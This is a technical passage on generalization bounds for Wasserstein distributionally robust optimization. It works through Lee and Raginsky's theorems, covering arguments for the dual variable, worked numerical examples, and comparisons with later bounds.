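The function $\varphi_{\lambda^*,f^*}$ does not depend on the sample. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded variables is likely to be from its mean, therefore bounds the second deviation by $M\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta/2$. The first deviation is harder to control because $\hat f$ and $\hat\lambda$ depend on the data. It requires a bound that holds for all the penalized losses that training could produce, and we have not yet restricted $\hat\lambda$ beyond requiring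 it to be nonnegative.

### A limit on the dual variable

The Lipschitz assumption confines $\hat\lambda$ to a bounded interval. An adversary with radius $\rho$ moves the mass an average distance of at most $\rho$, whatever the order $p$, so it raises the risk of an $L$-Lipschitz loss by at most $L\rho$. By duality, the robust risk on the sample equals $\hat\lambda\rho^p$ plus the average penalized loss, and that average is at least the ordinary risk. The robust risk therefore exceeds the ordinary risk by at least $\hat\lambda\rho^p$. Comparing the two statements gives $\hat\lambda\rho^p\le L\rho$, or

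$$\hat\lambda\le\frac{L}{\rho^{p-1}}.$$

Lee and Raginsky reach the same limit by working with the dual problem. They bound the gain from moving a point a distance $t$ by $Lt-\lambda t^p$. For $p>1$, they evaluate the dual objective at $\lambda=L/(p\rho^{p-1})$, where $t=\rho$ maximizes this bound. The objective there exceeds the ordinary risk by at most $L\rho$, and its value at the minimizer $\hat\lambda$ is no larger.

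No smaller limit on $\lambda$ holds for all Lipschitz losses. Suppose the space has only two points, a distance $\rho$ apart, with all the data at the first point. Let the loss be 0 at the first point and $L\rho$ at the second. Then the dual objective equals $L\rho$ for every $\lambda$ up to $L/\rho^{p-1}$, so this largest value is one of the minimizers. For a linear loss on the real line, the optimal $\lambda$ is $L/(p\rho^{p-1})$, which is smaller by a factor of $p$.

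When $p=1$, the limit is $L$ at every radius, but for $p>1$ it grows as the radius shrinks. In *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning*, Tu, Zhang and Tao (2018) adapt the argument for $p=1$ by replacing the common Lipschitz constant with a weaker condition. For each loss and each example $z$, they require only a finite constant that bounds how fast the loss can rise with distance from $z$. They also note that $\hat\lambda\le M/\rho$, because the budget term $\hat\lambda\rho$ cannot exceed the robust risk, which is at most $M$.

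### Covering losses and dual variables together

Write $\ell=L/\rho^{p-1}$ for the length of the interval that contains $\hat\lambda$, and let

$$\Phi=\{\varphi_{\lambda,f}:f\in F,\ 0\le\lambda\le\ell\}$$

be the class of penalized losses that training could produce. A cover of $\Phi$ can be built from a cover of $F$ and a grid of values of $\lambda$, provided that small changes in $f$ and $\lambda$ change the penalized loss only slightly.

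Fix a starting point $z$ and a destination $z'$. Replacing $f$ by $g$ changes the loss at the destination by at most $\|f-g\|_\infty$. Replacing $\lambda$ by $\lambda'$ changes the transport penalty by $|\lambda-\lambda'|\,d(z,z')^p$, which is at most $|\lambda-\lambda'|\,\mathrm{diam}^p$. The difference between loss and penalty therefore changes by at most the sum of these two amounts at every destination. Its largest value over destinations changes by no more than that, which gives

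$$\|\varphi_{\lambda,f}-\varphi_{\lambda',g}\|_\infty\le\|f-g\|_\infty+\mathrm{diam}^p\,|\lambda-\lambda'|.$$

The bounded space matters here. Without it, a tiny change in $\lambda$ could change the penalty on a very long move by any amount.

To cover $\Phi$ at scale $u$, we allow an error of $u/2$ from the loss and $u/2$ from the dual variable $\lambda$. We cover $F$ by balls of radius $u/2$ and place grid points in the interval so that every $\lambda$ lies within $u/(2\,\mathrm{diam}^p)$ of one of them. Each pair of a ball centre and a grid point gives one centre for $\Phi$. The covering number of $\Phi$ is therefore at most the product of the two counts, and its logarithm is at most the sum of their logarithms. Since $\sqrt{a+b}\le\sqrt a+\sqrt b$, the entropy integral of $\Phi$ is at most the sum of one integral for the losses and one for the dual variable.

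The first is $\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log N(F,u/2)}\,du=2\,C(F)$. For the second, covering an interval of length $\ell$ to within $v$ takes at most $\ell/v$ points when $v\le\ell/2$ and a single point when $v$ is larger. Substituting $v=u/(2\,\mathrm{diam}^p)$ and $w=v/\ell$ bounds the second integral by

$$2\,\ell\,\mathrm{diam}^p\int_0^{1/2}\sqrt{\log\frac1w}\,dw .$$

The remaining integral is about 0.63, and Lee and Raginsky round it up to 1. Hence

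$$C(\Phi)\le2\,C(F)+\frac{2\,L\,\mathrm{diam}^p}{\rho^{p-1}}.$$

The dual variable $\lambda$ adds a single parameter, but its scale can still dominate the bound because $\mathrm{diam}^p$ multiplies every change in $\lambda$.

### Dudley's integral and the constants

With random signs, the penalized losses form a sub-Gaussian process, as the original losses did, so Dudley's bound $\mathfrak{R}_n(\Phi)\le12\,C(\Phi)/\sqrt n$ applies. It bounds the Rademacher complexity by $24\,C(F)/\sqrt n+24\,L\,\mathrm{diam}^p/(\sqrt n\,\rho^{p-1})$. Symmetrization doubles this bound, so both constants become 48.

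The first term of the theorem comes from covering the losses, the second from covering the dual variable, and the third from the two concentration inequalities. Lee and Raginsky allow $2M\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ for the random variation of the first deviation and $M\sqrt{\log(2/\delta)/(2n)}$ for the second, so the third term has a factor of 3. By McDiarmid's inequality, half of the first allowance is enough, which lowers the factor to 2, and Tu and colleagues use this smaller value in their bound on the gap. The original proof has an additional factor $C_0$ in the complexity bound for Theorem 2, which looks like a misprint because it does not appear in the theorem or follow from the derivation.

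The theorem also bounds the excess risk of $\hat f$ when the distribution shifts after training to some $Q$ within the ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$. The risk of $\hat f$ on $Q$ is at most its robust risk on $P$. Any two distributions in the ball are at most $2\rho$ apart, so the robust risk of an $L$-Lipschitz loss exceeds its risk on $Q$ by at most $2L\rho$. Applying this to the hypothesis with the lowest risk on $Q$ shows that the ordinary excess risk of $\hat f$ on $Q$ is at most the right side of the theorem plus $2L\rho$, which does not depend on the sample size.

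### Why the covering uses the supremum norm

The joint covering argument needs the sup-norm distance $\|f-g\|_\infty$ because the supremum in the penalized loss runs over all points to which mass can be moved, and the worst-case distribution may put mass where there are no data.

In the two-hypothesis example, $f_1$ and $g_1$ agree on all the data, but their penalized losses can differ by the full supremum distance between the two functions. Both are 0 below $z=1$. From that point on, $f_1$ is 100 and $g_1$ is 500. With $p=1$ and $\lambda=1000$, moving a point from 0.9 to 1 incurs a penalty of 100, so the penalized losses at 0.9 are 0 for $f_1$ and 400 for $g_1$.

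Lee and Raginsky use this to argue against Rademacher complexity as the measure of richness. For each radius, they choose the height $\alpha$ of the jump so that robust training selects the wrong hypothesis with a fixed probability. The excess robust risk in those failures then grows in proportion to $\rho^{-p^2/(p+1)}$ as the radius shrinks. With $p=1$, ten training points and a failure probability of 5%, a radius of 0.005 gives $\alpha\approx52$ and an excess of about 4.2. A radius of 0.0005 gives $\alpha\approx518$ and an excess of about 15.4. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the same in both cases. However, the largest loss $M$ equals $\alpha$, so a bound that combined Rademacher complexity with $M$ might still hold.

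A different construction also rules out that combination. Let the space have $k$ columns, each with a low point and a high point 0.01 above it, where moving to another column adds 1 to the distance. The data are uniform on the low points. Every loss in the class is 0 on the low points, and the class contains every pattern of zeros and ones on the high points. The Rademacher complexity is therefore 0 at every sample size, while $M=1$ and $L=100$.

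Suppose that there are at least twice as many columns as training examples, and consider the loss that is 0 in every column containing a training example and 1 at all the other high points. Let $p=1$ and $\rho=0.005$. On the sample, an adversary can increase the loss only by moving mass to another column. The budget allows less than 0.5% of the mass to move that far, so the robust risk on the sample is below 0.005. On $P$, at least half of the mass lies directly under a high point with loss 1. Moving half of the mass up by 0.01 uses the whole budget, so the robust risk is 0.5. The gap of almost 0.5 persists for any sample size $n$ as long as there are at least $2n$ columns. Therefore, no bound on the gap that depends only on $M$, $L$, the diameter, the radius and the Rademacher complexity on the data can shrink to 0 as $n$ grows.

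The entropy integral does reflect the difference. Any two of the $2^k$ patterns are 1 apart in the supremum norm, so $C(F)=\tfrac12\sqrt{k\log2}$. The covering bound is informative only when $n$ is much larger than $k$, and a sample that large contains points from nearly every column.

Tu and colleagues consider dependence on dimension an unavoidable weakness of covering numbers, and speculate that using the Rademacher complexity of the hypothesis class could remove it. The column example shows that this cannot work for the Wasserstein robust risk in general, although it may work for particular classes of functions whose values on the data determine their values elsewhere. Linear functions have this property when the data span all directions. Le and Malick keep the supremum-norm entropy integral in their guarantees. They point out that it is proportional to the square root of the number of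 parameters for any class with parameters in a closed, bounded set and a loss that is jointly Lipschitz in the parameters and data.

### A bound that depends on the data

Theorem 2 needs the Lipschitz assumption only to limit $\lambda$. Lee and Raginsky's Theorem 1 does without it by paying a small charge for each value of the dual variable. For any $t>0$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-2t^2}$, every $f\in F$ satisfies

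$$R_{\rho,p}(P,f)\le\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{(\lambda+1)\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z_i)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(\lambda+1)}{n}}\Big\}+\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{Mt}{\sqrt n}.$$

The right side depends on the observed sample, and the best $\lambda$ may differ between hypotheses. There is a companion statement with $P$ and $P_n$ exchanged.

The proof first fixes $\lambda$. For the same $\lambda$, the penalized losses of $f$ and $g$ differ by at most $\|f-g\|_\infty$, so the class of these losses has an entropy integral no larger than $C(F)$. Symmetrization, Dudley's bound and McDiarmid's inequality then show that, with probability at least $1-e^{-2t^2}$, the deviation is at most $24\,C(F)/\sqrt n+Mt/\sqrt n$ for all $f$ simultaneously. The constant is 24 rather than 48 because, with $\lambda$ fixed, the allowed approximation error doesn't have to be split between the cover and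 a grid for $\lambda$.

A union bound extends this to all positive integers $k$. It adds up the failure probabilities, so they must decrease fast enough for the sum to be finite. For $\lambda=k$, the proof uses a larger deviation, with $t_k=t+\sqrt{\log k}$ in place of $t$. Since $t_k^2\ge t^2+\log k$, the total failure probability is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^\infty e^{-2t_k^2}\le e^{-2t^2}\sum_{k=1}^\infty\frac1{k^2}\le2e^{-2t^2}.$$

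Any real $\lambda\ge0$ has a positive integer $k$ between $\lambda$ and $\lambda+1$. Rounding up to $k$ cannot increase the penalized loss, because a higher penalty only reduces the gain from moving a point. It raises the budget term by at most $\rho^p$, and the larger deviation adds at most $M\sqrt{\log(\lambda+1)/n}$. Lee and Raginsky adapted this technique from Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, which uses it for classifiers that separate the classes by a margin. The margin there plays the role of $\lambda$.

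Theorem 1 applies to the discontinuous hypothesis $f_1$, which Theorem 2 excludes. Take $\alpha=100$, $p=1$ and $\rho=0.005$ again, so that the robust risk of $f_1$ on $P$ is 10, and suppose there are a million examples. At $\lambda=1000$, the budget term and the average penalized loss are each about 5, and the term for the choice of $\lambda$ adds about 0.26. The two hypotheses are 99 apart in the supremum norm, so $C(F)\approx41$ and the complexity term is about 0.99. At 95% confidence the last term is about 0.14. The bound is about 11.4, reasonably close to the true value of 10. With only ten examples, the term for the choice of $\lambda$ alone is about 83, nearly as large as the greatest possible loss.

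The extra $\rho^p$ from rounding does not vanish as the sample grows. Taking the union bound over multiples of $1/\sqrt n$ instead of integers reduces this term to $\rho^p/\sqrt n$ and changes $\log(\lambda+1)$ to $\log(\lambda\sqrt n+1)$.

Theorem 1 bounds the robust risk of each hypothesis separately and does not by itself compare $\hat f$ with the best hypothesis in the class. Lee and Raginsky give a third theorem for that comparison, which does not assume uniform smoothness. It requires only one well-behaved hypothesis in the class, but its bound depends more strongly on the radius.

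### One neuron in ten dimensions

Lee and Raginsky's Corollary 1 applies Theorem 2 with $p=1$ to the single neuron with quadratic loss considered earlier. The weights again lie in the unit ball of $\mathbb{R}^d$, while the inputs may now fill a ball of any radius $r_0$ and the labels any interval from $-B$ to $B$. Write $S_0$ for the largest size of the activation function $s$ and $S_1$ for the largest size of its slope. The two complexity terms then add up to $C_1/\sqrt n$, where

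$$C_1=48\,(S_0+B)\Big(3\,S_1r_0\sqrt d+4\sqrt2\,(S_1+1)\sqrt{B^2+r_0^2}\Big).$$

For $s=\tanh$, $r_0=B=1$ and $d=10$, the loss is at most $M=(1+1)^2=4$. The entropy integral is at most $1.5\,D\sqrt d$ with $D=4$, as computed earlier for a ball of parameters, so the first term of $C_1$ is $48\times18.97\approx911$. Lee and Raginsky's estimate of the Lipschitz constant is $L=8\sqrt2\approx11.3$, and the diameter is at most $2\sqrt2\approx2.8$, so the second term is $48\times32=1536$. The sum is $C_1\approx2{,}450$.

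No hypothesis can have an excess robust risk above 4, so the bound is vacuous until $2450/\sqrt n$ falls below 4, which takes roughly 374,000 examples even ignoring the confidence term. Reducing the complexity terms to 0.4 takes 100 times as many. The dual variable is a single number, but covering it accounts for more than 60% of the constant and contributes more than covering all the weights up to $d=28$.

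Some of the looseness is easy to remove. Bounding the gradient of the loss directly gives $L=4\sqrt2$, half the original estimate. Keeping the exact values of the two integrals instead of rounding them up reduces the constant further, to about 1,340. The bound then becomes informative at around 113,000 examples, which is still a lot for a model with ten weights.

Most of the remaining looseness comes from chaining. A single cover avoids it, as it did for the ordinary gap. Cover $F$ at scale $u$, and choose grid points so that the error from $\lambda$ is also at most $u$. Every penalized loss then lies within $2u$ of one of $N$ functions, where for the neuron

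$$N\le\Big(\frac{12}{u}\Big)^{10}\Big\lceil\frac{16}{u}\Big\rceil .$$

The second factor is the number of grid points, computed with the original estimate $L\,\mathrm{diam}=32$. The functions take values between 0 and 4, so subtracting 2 from each leaves values between $-2$ and $2$. This shift does not change the Rademacher complexity, because the random signs average to zero. The standard bound for a maximum over finitely many functions then gives $\mathfrak{R}_n(\Phi)\le2u+2\sqrt{2\log N/n}$. Symmetrization doubles this bound. With 10,000 examples and $u=0.04$, the complexity part of the bound on the excess robust risk is about 0.61.

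| Argument for the neuron, $p=1$ | Complexity terms at $n=10{,}000$ | Examples needed to fall below 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Corollary 1 | 24.5 | 374,000 |
| Same proof, tighter constants | 13.4 | 113,000 |
| Single cover of losses and $\lambda$ | 0.61 | under 200 |

With Lee and Raginsky's confidence term at $\delta=0.05$, the single-cover bound at 10,000 examples is about 0.77. The first and last rows differ only because the two proofs turn covering numbers into a bound in different ways. Both proofs use the same duality, limit on $\lambda$ and joint cover. As with the ordinary gap, chaining gives the smaller bound only at sample sizes far beyond any real data set.

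At a small radius, Corollary 1 is also weaker than the guarantee the same theory gives for ordinary training. Lee and Raginsky note that if ordinary risk minimization selects an $L$-Lipschitz hypothesis, the excess robust risk of that hypothesis is at most its ordinary excess risk plus $L\rho$. The $L\rho$ term does not shrink as the sample grows, but for the neuron at $\rho=0.01$ it is only about 0.11. The chaining bound on the ordinary excess risk has a complexity term of $24\,C(F)/\sqrt n$, or about $455/\sqrt n$. Ignoring the confidence terms, the guarantee for ordinary training is tighter than Corollary 1 until the sample reaches about 310 million examples. This does not mean that ordinary training is more robust, since both guarantees are loose.

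### Gaussian kernels

Corollary 2 replaces the neuron with a class with infinitely many parameters. A Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-x'\|_2^2/\sigma^2)$ is a bump of width $\sigma$ centred at $x'$. Weighted sums of such bumps and their limits form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, where a function's norm bounds its size and how fast it can vary. The predictors are the functions with norm at most $r$, and the loss is again quadratic with $p=1$.

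These functions are so smooth that the logarithm of their covering number grows only like a power of $\log(1/u)$. The entropy integral is therefore finite, and the bound still falls as $1/\sqrt n$. However, the term that comes from covering the predictors is $C_1(r^2+Br)/\sqrt n$ with

$$C_1=48\sqrt d\,\Big(2\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac{d+3}2,\log2\big)+(\log2)^{\frac{d+1}2}\Big)\Big(32+\frac{2560\,d\,r_0^2}{\sigma^2}\Big)^{\frac{d+1}2},$$

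where $\Gamma(a,v)=\int_v^\infty x^{a-1}e^{-x}dx$ is the incomplete gamma function. The last factor has $d$ in both the base and the exponent, so the constant grows even faster than exponentially in the dimension. With $r_0=\sigma=1$, it is about 300,000 for one-dimensional inputs and about $1.5\times10^{29}$ for $d=10$. No data set could make such a bound informative in ten dimensions.

The older covering estimate that Lee and Raginsky use, due to Cucker and Zhou, accounts for nearly all of this. Steinwart and Fischer (2019), in *A Closer Look at Covering Number Bounds for Gaussian Kernels*, prove an estimate with explicit and much smaller constants. For functions of norm at most 1 on the unit ball with $\sigma=1$, they obtain

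$$\log N(u)\le K_d\,\frac{\big(\log(4/u)\big)^{d+1}}{\big(\log\log(4/u)\big)^d}\quad\text{for }0<u\le1,$$

and $K_d$ is at most 30 in every dimension. For $d=10$ it is about 15.

Using this estimate in the entropy integral for $d=10$ and $r=r_0=B=\sigma=1$ reduces the term for the predictors from about $3\times10^{29}/\sqrt n$ to about $2\times10^5/\sqrt n$. The largest possible loss is again 4 in this setting, so the bound is still vacuous until $n$ reaches nearly 3 billion.

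## How the bound depends on the radius of the ball

In Theorem 2 the radius $\rho$ appears only in the term for the dual variable, $48L\,\mathrm{diam}^p/(\sqrt n\,\rho^{p-1})$. For $p=1$ the radius cancels. For $p>1$ the term grows without limit as $\rho$ shrinks to 0, even though at $\rho=0$ the ball contains only its centre and robust learning becomes ordinary learning, which has a finite bound. Lee and Raginsky note that their theorem recovers the rate for ordinary learning when $p=1$ but not for larger $p$.

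The difference between $p=1$ and $p=2$ comes from the Lipschitz assumption. Moving a data point a distance $t$ raises an $L$-Lipschitz loss by at most $Lt$. With $p=1$, the penalty at $\lambda=L$ is also $Lt$, so no move increases the loss minus the penalty. With $p=2$, the penalty is $\lambda t^2$, so moves shorter than $L/\lambda$ can still increase it at any finite $\lambda$. When the radius is small, the adversary makes short moves, and only a large $\lambda$ limits them.

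The alternative assumption that $f(z')-f(z)\le\lambda\,d(z,z')^p$ for all pairs is too strong when $p>1$, because on an interval only constant functions satisfy it. If we split a path of length $t$ into $k$ equal steps, the loss can rise by at most $k\lambda(t/k)^p=\lambda t^p/k^{p-1}$ along the path, which tends to zero as $k$ grows.

### Small radii and Lipschitz losses

For Lipschitz losses, the growth comes from the proof and not from the learning problem. Lee and Raginsky do not make the following comparison, but it needs only the fact that the robust risk of an $L$-Lipschitz loss exceeds its ordinary risk by at most $L\rho$, on $P$ and on the sample alike. Let $\hat f$ minimize the robust risk on the sample and $f^*$ the robust risk on $P$. Write $\Delta=R(P,\hat f)-R(P_n,\hat f)$ and $\Delta^*=R(P_n,f^*)-R(P,f^*)$ for the two ordinary deviations. Then

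$$\begin{aligned}R_{\rho,p}(P,\hat f)&\le R(P,\hat f)+L\rho=R(P_n,\hat f)+\Delta+L\rho\\&\le R_{\rho,p}(P_n,f^*)+\Delta+L\rho\\&\le R(P_n,f^*)+\Delta+2L\rho\\&\le R_{\rho,p}(P,f^*)+\Delta+\Delta^*+2L\rho.\end{aligned}$$

The second line holds because the robust risk is never below the ordinary risk and $\hat f$ has the smallest robust risk on the sample. The excess robust risk is therefore at most the ordinary deviations plus $2L\rho$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this gives

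$$R_{\rho,p}(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R_{\rho,p}(P,f)\le\frac{24\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+2L\rho+2M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The table compares $2L\rho$ with the dual-variable term of Theorem 2 for $L=\mathrm{diam}=1$ and $n=10{,}000$.

| Radius $\rho$ | Theorem 2, $p=1$ | Theorem 2, $p=2$ ($0.48/\rho$) | $2L\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 4.8 | 0.20 |
| 0.03 | 0.48 | 16 | 0.06 |

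If the losses lie between 0 and 1, the excess cannot be more than 1, so the values 4.8 and 16 carry no information. The term $2L\rho$ is the smaller one whenever $2\rho^p<48\,\mathrm{diam}^p/\sqrt n$, that is, whenever $\rho<\mathrm{diam}\,(24/\sqrt n)^{1/p}$. With 10,000 examples, this threshold is $0.24\,\mathrm{diam}$ for $p=1$ and about $0.49\,\mathrm{diam}$ for $p=2$. With a million examples, it falls to $0.024\,\mathrm{diam}$ and about $0.15\,\mathrm{diam}$. The new bound's advantage at small radii is larger than this comparison shows, because the new bound also has 24 instead of 48 in front of $C(F)$.

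The term $2L\rho$ does not shrink as the sample grows. If we always take the smaller of the two terms, that term is largest for $p=2$ when the radius equals the threshold. Its value there is $2L\,\mathrm{diam}\sqrt{24/\sqrt n}$, which falls only as $n^{-1/4}$.

### Bounds that hardly depend on the radius

The joint cover in the proof of Theorem 2 is larger than necessary at large $\lambda$. It allows the penalized loss to change by $\mathrm{diam}^p$ per unit of $\lambda$, as if the adversary might still move mass across the whole space. At $\lambda=L/\rho^{p-1}$, only moves shorter than $\rho$ can increase the loss by more than the transport penalty, so the penalized loss changes by at most $\rho^p$ per unit of $\lambda$.

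Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, remove the radius by treating large values of $\lambda$ together. For $p=2$ the penalized loss exceeds the loss itself by at most

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\{Lt-\lambda t^2\}=\frac{L^2}{4\lambda}.$$

For $p=2$, the penalized loss lies within $u$ of $f$ when $\lambda\ge L^2/(4u)$, so a cover at scale $u$ can use $f$ for all these values of $\lambda$. Only the interval from 0 to $L^2/(4u)$ needs a grid, which has about $L^2\mathrm{diam}^2/(8u^2)$ points. For other $p>1$, the number of points grows like $u^{-p}$, so the dual variable adds about as much complexity as $p$ ordinary parameters. The entropy integral stays finite and does not depend on $\rho$.

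If we use this cover in the earlier proof for $p=2$ and split the error equally between the losses and $\lambda$, the dual-variable term is about $31\,L\,\mathrm{diam}/\sqrt n$. In the table's example, this term is 0.31 at every radius. Birrell and Shen state their theorems for adversaries that change only inputs, and for more general transport costs. The argument also covers label changes when the cost is $d(z,z')^p$ and the losses are Lipschitz in the input and label together.

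An even smaller term follows from two results in Lee and Raginsky's own paper. The union bound behind their Theorem 1 costs only the logarithm of $\lambda$, and the Lipschitz assumption gives $\hat\lambda\le L/\rho^{p-1}$. With the finer spacing $1/\sqrt n$ between values of $\lambda$, the dual-variable term becomes

$$\frac{\rho^p}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log\!\big(1+\sqrt n\,L/\rho^{p-1}\big)}{n}},$$

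and the coefficient of $C(F)/\sqrt n$ drops to 24. Hoeffding's inequality for $f^*$ then turns this into a bound on the excess risk, as in Theorem 2. For $p=2$ and $M=1$ in the same example, the term is about 0.03 at all three radii. It still grows as $\rho$ shrinks, but so slowly that at $\rho=10^{-6}$ it is only about 0.043.

### One smooth hypothesis and large radii

Lee and Raginsky's Theorem 3 drops the assumption that the losses share a Lipschitz constant. It instead requires the class to contain a hypothesis $f_0$ with $f_0(z)\le C_0\,d(z,z_0)^p$ for some point $z_0$ and constant $C_0$. The other losses may be discontinuous. In regression with quadratic loss and $p=2$, the predictor that is always 0 satisfies this condition with $C_0=1$, because its loss $y^2$ is at most the squared distance from $(x,y)$ to $(x_0,0)$ for any input $x_0$.

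The smooth hypothesis limits the dual variable of whichever hypothesis training selects. The budget term $\hat\lambda\rho^p$ is part of the robust risk of $\hat f$ on the sample, and that risk is no larger than the robust risk of $f_0$. The triangle inequality gives $d(z',z_0)^p\le2^{p-1}\big(d(z,z_0)^p+d(z,z')^p\big)$. If we set $\lambda=2^{p-1}C_0$ in the dual for $f_0$, the transport penalty cancels the part that depends on $z'$, and the robust risk of $f_0$ is at most $2^{p-1}C_0(\rho^p+\mathrm{diam}^p)$. Hence

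$$\hat\lambda\le2^{p-1}C_0\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\mathrm{diam}}{\rho}\Big)^p\Big).$$

The rest of the proof is the same as for Theorem 2. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the excess robust risk is at most

$$\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{24\,C_0(2\,\mathrm{diam})^p}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\mathrm{diam}}{\rho}\Big)^p\Big)+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The second term falls as $\rho$ grows. For $C_0=\mathrm{diam}=1$, $p=2$ and 10,000 examples, it is 4.8 at $\rho=0.5$, 97 at $\rho=0.1$ and about 1,070 at $\rho=0.03$. Lee and Raginsky interpret the radius as a regularizer that removes unsmooth hypotheses by comparing them with $f_0$. They add that robust risk can differ more from ordinary risk when the radius is larger, so a smaller excess robust risk does not necessarily mean better performance on the original distribution.

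Much of this dependence again comes from the cover. A robust risk is at most $M$, so $\hat\lambda\le M/\rho^p$ even without a smooth hypothesis. The logarithmic argument then gives a dual-variable term of

$$\frac{\rho^p}{\sqrt n}+M\sqrt{\frac{\log\!\big(1+\sqrt n\,M/\rho^p\big)}{n}}.$$

With $M=1$ this is about 0.034 at $\rho=0.03$, where Theorem 3 gives 1,070. The smooth hypothesis can still lower the limit on $\hat\lambda$ in a class where $M$ is very large, but the bound now depends on that limit only logarithmically.

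The excess should fall at large radii because, once $\rho\ge\mathrm{diam}$, the ball around any centre contains every distribution on the space. The robust risk of $f$ is then the largest value of $f$, and the robust risk computed from the sample is the same, so the excess is 0. The bound in Theorem 3 does not fall to 0, since its second term is still 1.92 at $\rho=\mathrm{diam}$ in the example. Le and Malick treat large radii as degenerate, and their guarantees become vacuous when the radius is too large compared with what they call the critical radius.

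For $p=1$, Tu and colleagues obtain a dual-variable term that decreases towards 0 at large radii, because their interval for $\lambda$ has length at most $M/\rho$. They claim that the term also vanishes at $\rho=0, but this is not true in general. The interval for each loss shrinks to a point as $\rho\to0$, but the theorem requires one interval for the whole class. For a constant loss, the point is 0. For a loss that rises at the maximum rate $L$ from a training example, the point is close to $L$ in a small sample. A class that contains both losses therefore needs an interval of length close to $L$ at every small radius.

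### Losses that jump

Without a Lipschitz constant the $2L\rho$ argument fails, and Lee and Raginsky's two-hypothesis example shows how. There $f_0$ is always 1 and $f_1$ jumps from 0 to $\alpha$ at $z=1$, so both are constant on the data and their ordinary deviations are zero. In Appendix B of their paper, the worst distribution around $P$ moves all the mass in an interval just below 1 to the point 1. An interval of width $w$ uses a budget of

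$$\int_0^w t^p\,dt=\frac{w^{p+1}}{p+1},$$

and setting this equal to $\rho^p$ gives the robust risk of $f_1$ on $P$:

$$R_{\rho,p}(P,f_1)=\alpha\,w=\alpha\,(p+1)^{1/(p+1)}\rho^{p/(p+1)}.$$

For $p=1$ this is $\alpha\sqrt{2\rho}$. When $\rho$ is small, this is much larger than any fixed multiple of $\rho$, whereas for an $L$-Lipschitz loss the increase is at most $L\rho$.

Suppose $\alpha=100$, $p=1$ and there are ten training points. The excess robust risk that we cannot rule out with 95% confidence is $100\sqrt{2\rho}-1$ for radii between 0.00005 and about 0.0026, and 0 at other radii. Above this range, training selects $f_0$ on at least 95% of samples. Below it, $f_1$ has the smaller robust risk on $P$ as well, so selecting it is correct. The excess is largest at the upper end of the range, where it is about 6.2. With a hundred training points, the range ends near 0.0003 and the largest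 excess is about 1.4.

So the excess depends on $\rho$, but in a fixed class it stays bounded as $\rho$ goes to 0. It grows without bound in Lee and Raginsky's construction because $\alpha$, and so $M$, increases as $\rho$ shrinks. Relative to $M$, the excess falls, from about 8% at $\rho=0.005$ to 3% at $\rho=0.0005$ in the earlier example with ten points. The example rules out a bound that adds only a fixed multiple of $M\rho$ to the ordinary deviations, but it does not support the factor $\rho^{-p}$ in Theorem 3.

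### Gradient norms at small radii

For smooth losses, the extra gap caused by robustness should be smaller than either $L\rho$ or a fixed multiple of $1/\sqrt n$. *Generalization Bounds for (Wasserstein) Robust Optimization* (An and Gao, 2021) bases its fixed-radius theorems on the approximation

$$R_{\rho,p}(P,f)\approx R(P,f)+\rho\,\big(\mathbf{E}_P\|\nabla f(Z)\|^q\big)^{1/q},\qquad q=\frac p{p-1},$$

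for $p>1$ and small $\rho$. An adversary with a small budget moves each point a little way in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the size of the gradient determines the gain. For $p=2$, the second term is $\rho$ times the root mean square of the gradient. If we subtract the same approximation on the sample, the gap between robust risks is the ordinary gap plus $\rho$ times a difference of two gradient norms. That difference should itself shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so the extra gap should be of order $\rho/\sqrt n$.

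For the quadratic loss $f(z)=z^2$ with $p=2$ on a wide enough interval, the robust risk is exactly $(m+\rho)^2$, where $m$ is the root mean square of the data. Suppose the mean square is 1 on $P$ and 0.98 on the sample, and $\rho=0.1$. The ordinary gap is then 0.02 and the robust gap is about 0.022. Robustness adds only about 0.002 to the gap, while $L\rho$ is at least 0.2 for this loss.

An and Gao's Theorem 4 turns the approximation into a bound for $p>1$. Let $G$ be the class of functions $\|\nabla f\|^q$ for $f\in F$, and let $\eta$ be a positive lower limit on the gradient norm of every loss, both on $P$ and on the sample. For sufficiently small $\rho$, with probability at least $1-2e^{-t}$, every $f\in F$ satisfies

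$$\big|R_{\rho,p}(P_n,f)-R_{\rho,p}(P,f)\big|\le2\mathfrak R_n(F)+M\sqrt{\frac t{2n}}+\rho\,\frac{2\mathfrak R_n(G)+L^q\sqrt{t/(2n)}}{q\,\eta^{q-1}}+\text{remainder}.$$

The first two terms bound the ordinary gap. The third is linear in $\rho$, and the complexity of the gradient norms controls its size. The division by $q\,\eta^{q-1}$ comes from taking the $q$-th root, which is steep near 0.

The remainder contains the approximation errors. If gradients change in proportion to distance and $p=2$, it includes a constant times $\rho^2$ for the curvature of the losses. It also includes a term for data near kinks, where a loss has no gradient, which is also of order $\rho^2$ when the data do not cluster there. None of these terms shrinks as $n$ grows. Birrell and Shen object to earlier fixed-radius bounds for the same reason.

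Ignoring constants, the remainder exceeds the linear term when $\rho > n^{-1/2}$ and the ordinary gap when $\rho > n^{-1/4}$. With 10,000 examples, these thresholds are 0.01 and 0.1. The cruder term $L\rho$ exceeds the ordinary gap once $\rho$ passes 0.01, so for $p=2$ the gradient analysis extends the range of radii in which robustness adds little to the bound from about 0.01 to about 0.1.

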